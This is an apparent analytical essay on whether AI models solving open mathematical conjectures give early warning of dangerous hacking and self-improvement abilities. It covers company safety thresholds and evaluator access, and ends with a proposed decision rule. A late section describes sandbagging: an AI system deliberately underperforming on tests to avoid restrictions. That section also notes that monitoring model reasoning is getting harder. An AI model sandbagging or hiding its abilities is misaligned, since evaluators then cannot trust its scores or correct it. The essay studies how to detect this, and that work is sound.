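Even if mathematical ability and hacking ability are correlated, solving an open problem gives early warning only if it happens before AI develops dangerous hacking abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

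In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This more dangerous ability meets the definition of "Critical", the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's safety rules. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

| Date in 2026 | Mathematics | Hacking |
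|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solve #728 | |
| April | | Claude Mythos Preview completes the 32-step attack |
| May | OpenAI announces the unit distance disproof | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| August 1 | OpenAI publishes Astra's results on ten open problems | |
| August 7 | | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level |
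| September 1 | FrontierMath Erdős appears, with a score of 3% for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level |
| November 20 | Levent Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis | |

FrontierMath Erdős gave no advance warning of either hacking milestone. Its first results came about five months after the simulated attack and on the same day as the Critical rating. Twenty-five days before that rating, OpenAI had disclosed its suspicion about Astra, based on its own cyber tests (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

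GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a model whose level of hacking ability FrontierMath Erdős would have failed to flag. The AI Security Institute reported in May that the model had completed the 32-step attack, but in September it solved none of the 68 conjectures.

The same dates can support a different conclusion if someone chooses other milestones.

| Mathematical milestone | Compared with the simulated attack in April | Compared with the Critical rating on September 1 |
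|---|---|---|
| #728, in January | About 3 months earlier | About 8 months earlier |
| Unit distance disproof, on May 20 | About a month later | About 3½ months earlier |
| First results on FrontierMath Erdős, on September 1 | About 5 months later | The same day |

Problem #728 was minor and specialists had neglected it. Nobody had said beforehand that solving it would mean anything for computer security, so one could call it an eight-month warning only with hindsight.

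The dates are also those of announcements, which can come well after a system acquires an ability. Astra's mathematical results appeared six days before OpenAI's cyber warning, but both concerned the same model, so its mathematical ability may not have come first.

How much a solve should worry evaluators depends on how much more likely it is when a dangerous ability is about to appear than when it is not. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a dangerous ability appearing within six months at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a solve is twice as likely when the ability is coming, seeing one raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. If a solve is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 20%. Estimating that ratio would take many generations of models, some of which became dangerous and some of which did not, so two hacking milestones in one year are far too few.

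In AI research, the dangerous ability is fully autonomous self-improvement, and no one has disclosed achieving it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's statement in September that this "is not happening today". If it does happen, the mathematical results of 2026 will have come first, but so will many other developments, so the order alone would not show that the results were a warning.

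### What AI companies use as thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its safety rules, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of its thresholds depends on a mathematics score. In August 2026, OpenAI published Astra's ten mathematical results, but after the model's cyber tests six days later, it said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

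For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI produces new generations of models five times as fast as before for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this sign comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it triggers. It also says that OpenAI has not defined a "generation" precisely enough to measure, and that self-improvement was the only one of the three areas in which no outsider had evaluated GPT-5.5. It reports that Anthropic used a speed-up of two times instead of five. It proposes halting when AI systems can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months.

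OpenAI was already rewriting its rules by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late November it proposed that AI companies agree on shared thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, alongside other evaluations that it doesn't name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, its perplexity is

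(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. For two words with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. Open problems could help with all three weaknesses, because every company can attempt the same list, hard proofs depend on long reasoning, and anyone can check the proofs. They seem more useful for this than as an alarm for hacking, which evaluators can measure directly.

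Anthropic has a rule that doesn't depend on any score. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a summary of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives people time to test a model even if earlier tests showed no sign of danger.

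### Late and missed warnings

A test of released models gives a late warning if a company has not yet released its strongest model. Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on November 15 and announced it on November 20. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he first asked Amodei whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to go public. The delay was only five days, but no rule prevents a company from keeping such a result secret for months.

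Evaluators should test several versions of a model during training, because its abilities can improve between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate on the 32-step attack, though it was not a new release. Ten runs of FrontierMath Erdős would cost about $200,000, which is little for a company that trains such models. Getting access for outside evaluators is harder. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but argues that it falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports,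 but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Formalization can also hide ability, because a system may find a proof that it can't afford to write in Lean. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten tokens a line and GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, writing the long version would cost about $5,200 and the short one about $23. A proof can be far over a $300 budget or well within it, depending on how concisely the system writes. The remedy described earlier, having referees read the prose arguments from a sample of failed attempts, would take about 40 expert reports for every new model.

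A small budget has a similar effect, as GPT-6 Astra's more expensive solves showed. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack and found that results were still improving at that limit. The software used to run the model also matters. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a result in algebra, while Rethlas, a system that runs GPT-5.5 in a loop of writing and checking, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped develop some of the systems he compares and chose the examples himself, so the examples show only that such gaps occur. An evaluator could allow $10,000 each for ten of the 68 conjectures and use the best software available. That would cost up to $100,000, five times as much as a standard run, and the results would not be comparable with earlier scores.

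The hardest failure to detect is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does worse than it could. A system might sandbag if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. An evaluator may notice this on an ordinary test if a strong model misses questions that weaker models answer, but everyone expects failure on an open problem, so holding back looks the same as inability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists sandbagging among the areas that OpenAI was still researching and lacked good tests for.

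One remedy is to mix in solved but unpublished problems like those in First Proof, so that the evaluator knows roughly what the system should be able to do. Working mathematicians must supply new problems for each batch, and a system that recognizes the Hadwiger–Nelson problem could still hold back on it. Evaluators can also read the system's reasoning for signs of holding back. They need the full record of its work, though, and OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A developer could instead train the model briefly to produce accepted proofs and see whether its score jumps, but this requires access to the model itself.

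### A decision rule

A solved problem is weak evidence of danger, so it should lead to direct tests of dangerous abilities, and what happens next should depend on the results. The rule below is one way to do this. It applies to general models, not specialized provers, and its exact numbers are a matter of judgment.

| Result | What counts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No solves | The model solves none of the conjectures | Carry on with all other safety tests as planned |
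| One solve | The model solves one conjecture once | Have a specialist read the proof. Make five fresh attempts at the conjecture. Repeat the direct tests of hacking and AI research on the same model within two weeks |
| Repeated solves | The model solves each of two unrelated conjectures in at least three of five fresh attempts | Let outside evaluators test the newest internal version. Keep the model away from work on its successors until they report |
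| A jump across the set | The model solves at least six conjectures that the previous model failed, and fails none that it solved | Pause larger training runs until independent reviewers have examined the safeguards |

Five fresh attempts at a conjecture cost at most $1,500 in total and help distinguish reliable ability from luck. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in at least three of the five about 6% of the time, compared with 94% for a model with an 80% chance.

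The threshold for a jump comes from the paired test described earlier. If two equally good models got different results on six conjectures, the same model would solve all six only about 3% of the time. The evaluator should rerun the older model on the same budget, at a cost of about $20,000, and count closely related conjectures as one.

A pause would harm a company more than the other responses, since the company could lose its lead over competitors. There is some precedent for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safeguards before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. If companies adopted that policy in full, the last row of the table would add only an independent review.

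In the September run, GPT-6 Astra solved #74 and #126, then solved both again in all eight further attempts, which meets the standard for repeated solves. It solved two more conjectures than GPT-5.6 Sol, well below the number needed to count as a jump. OpenAI would have learned nothing new about hacking from the rule, because it had suspected the danger since August 7. But the rule would have given OpenAI a reason to let outsiders test Astra's ability at AI research before using Astra to help build the next model.

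GPT-5.5 solved nothing, so the rule would have left its other safety tests unchanged, including the simulated attack that it had already completed.

The Riemann proof would count as only one solve, because Alpöge guided the work and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts it took or what they cost. Within two weeks, the version of Claude he used would still need new tests of its hacking and AI research abilities.
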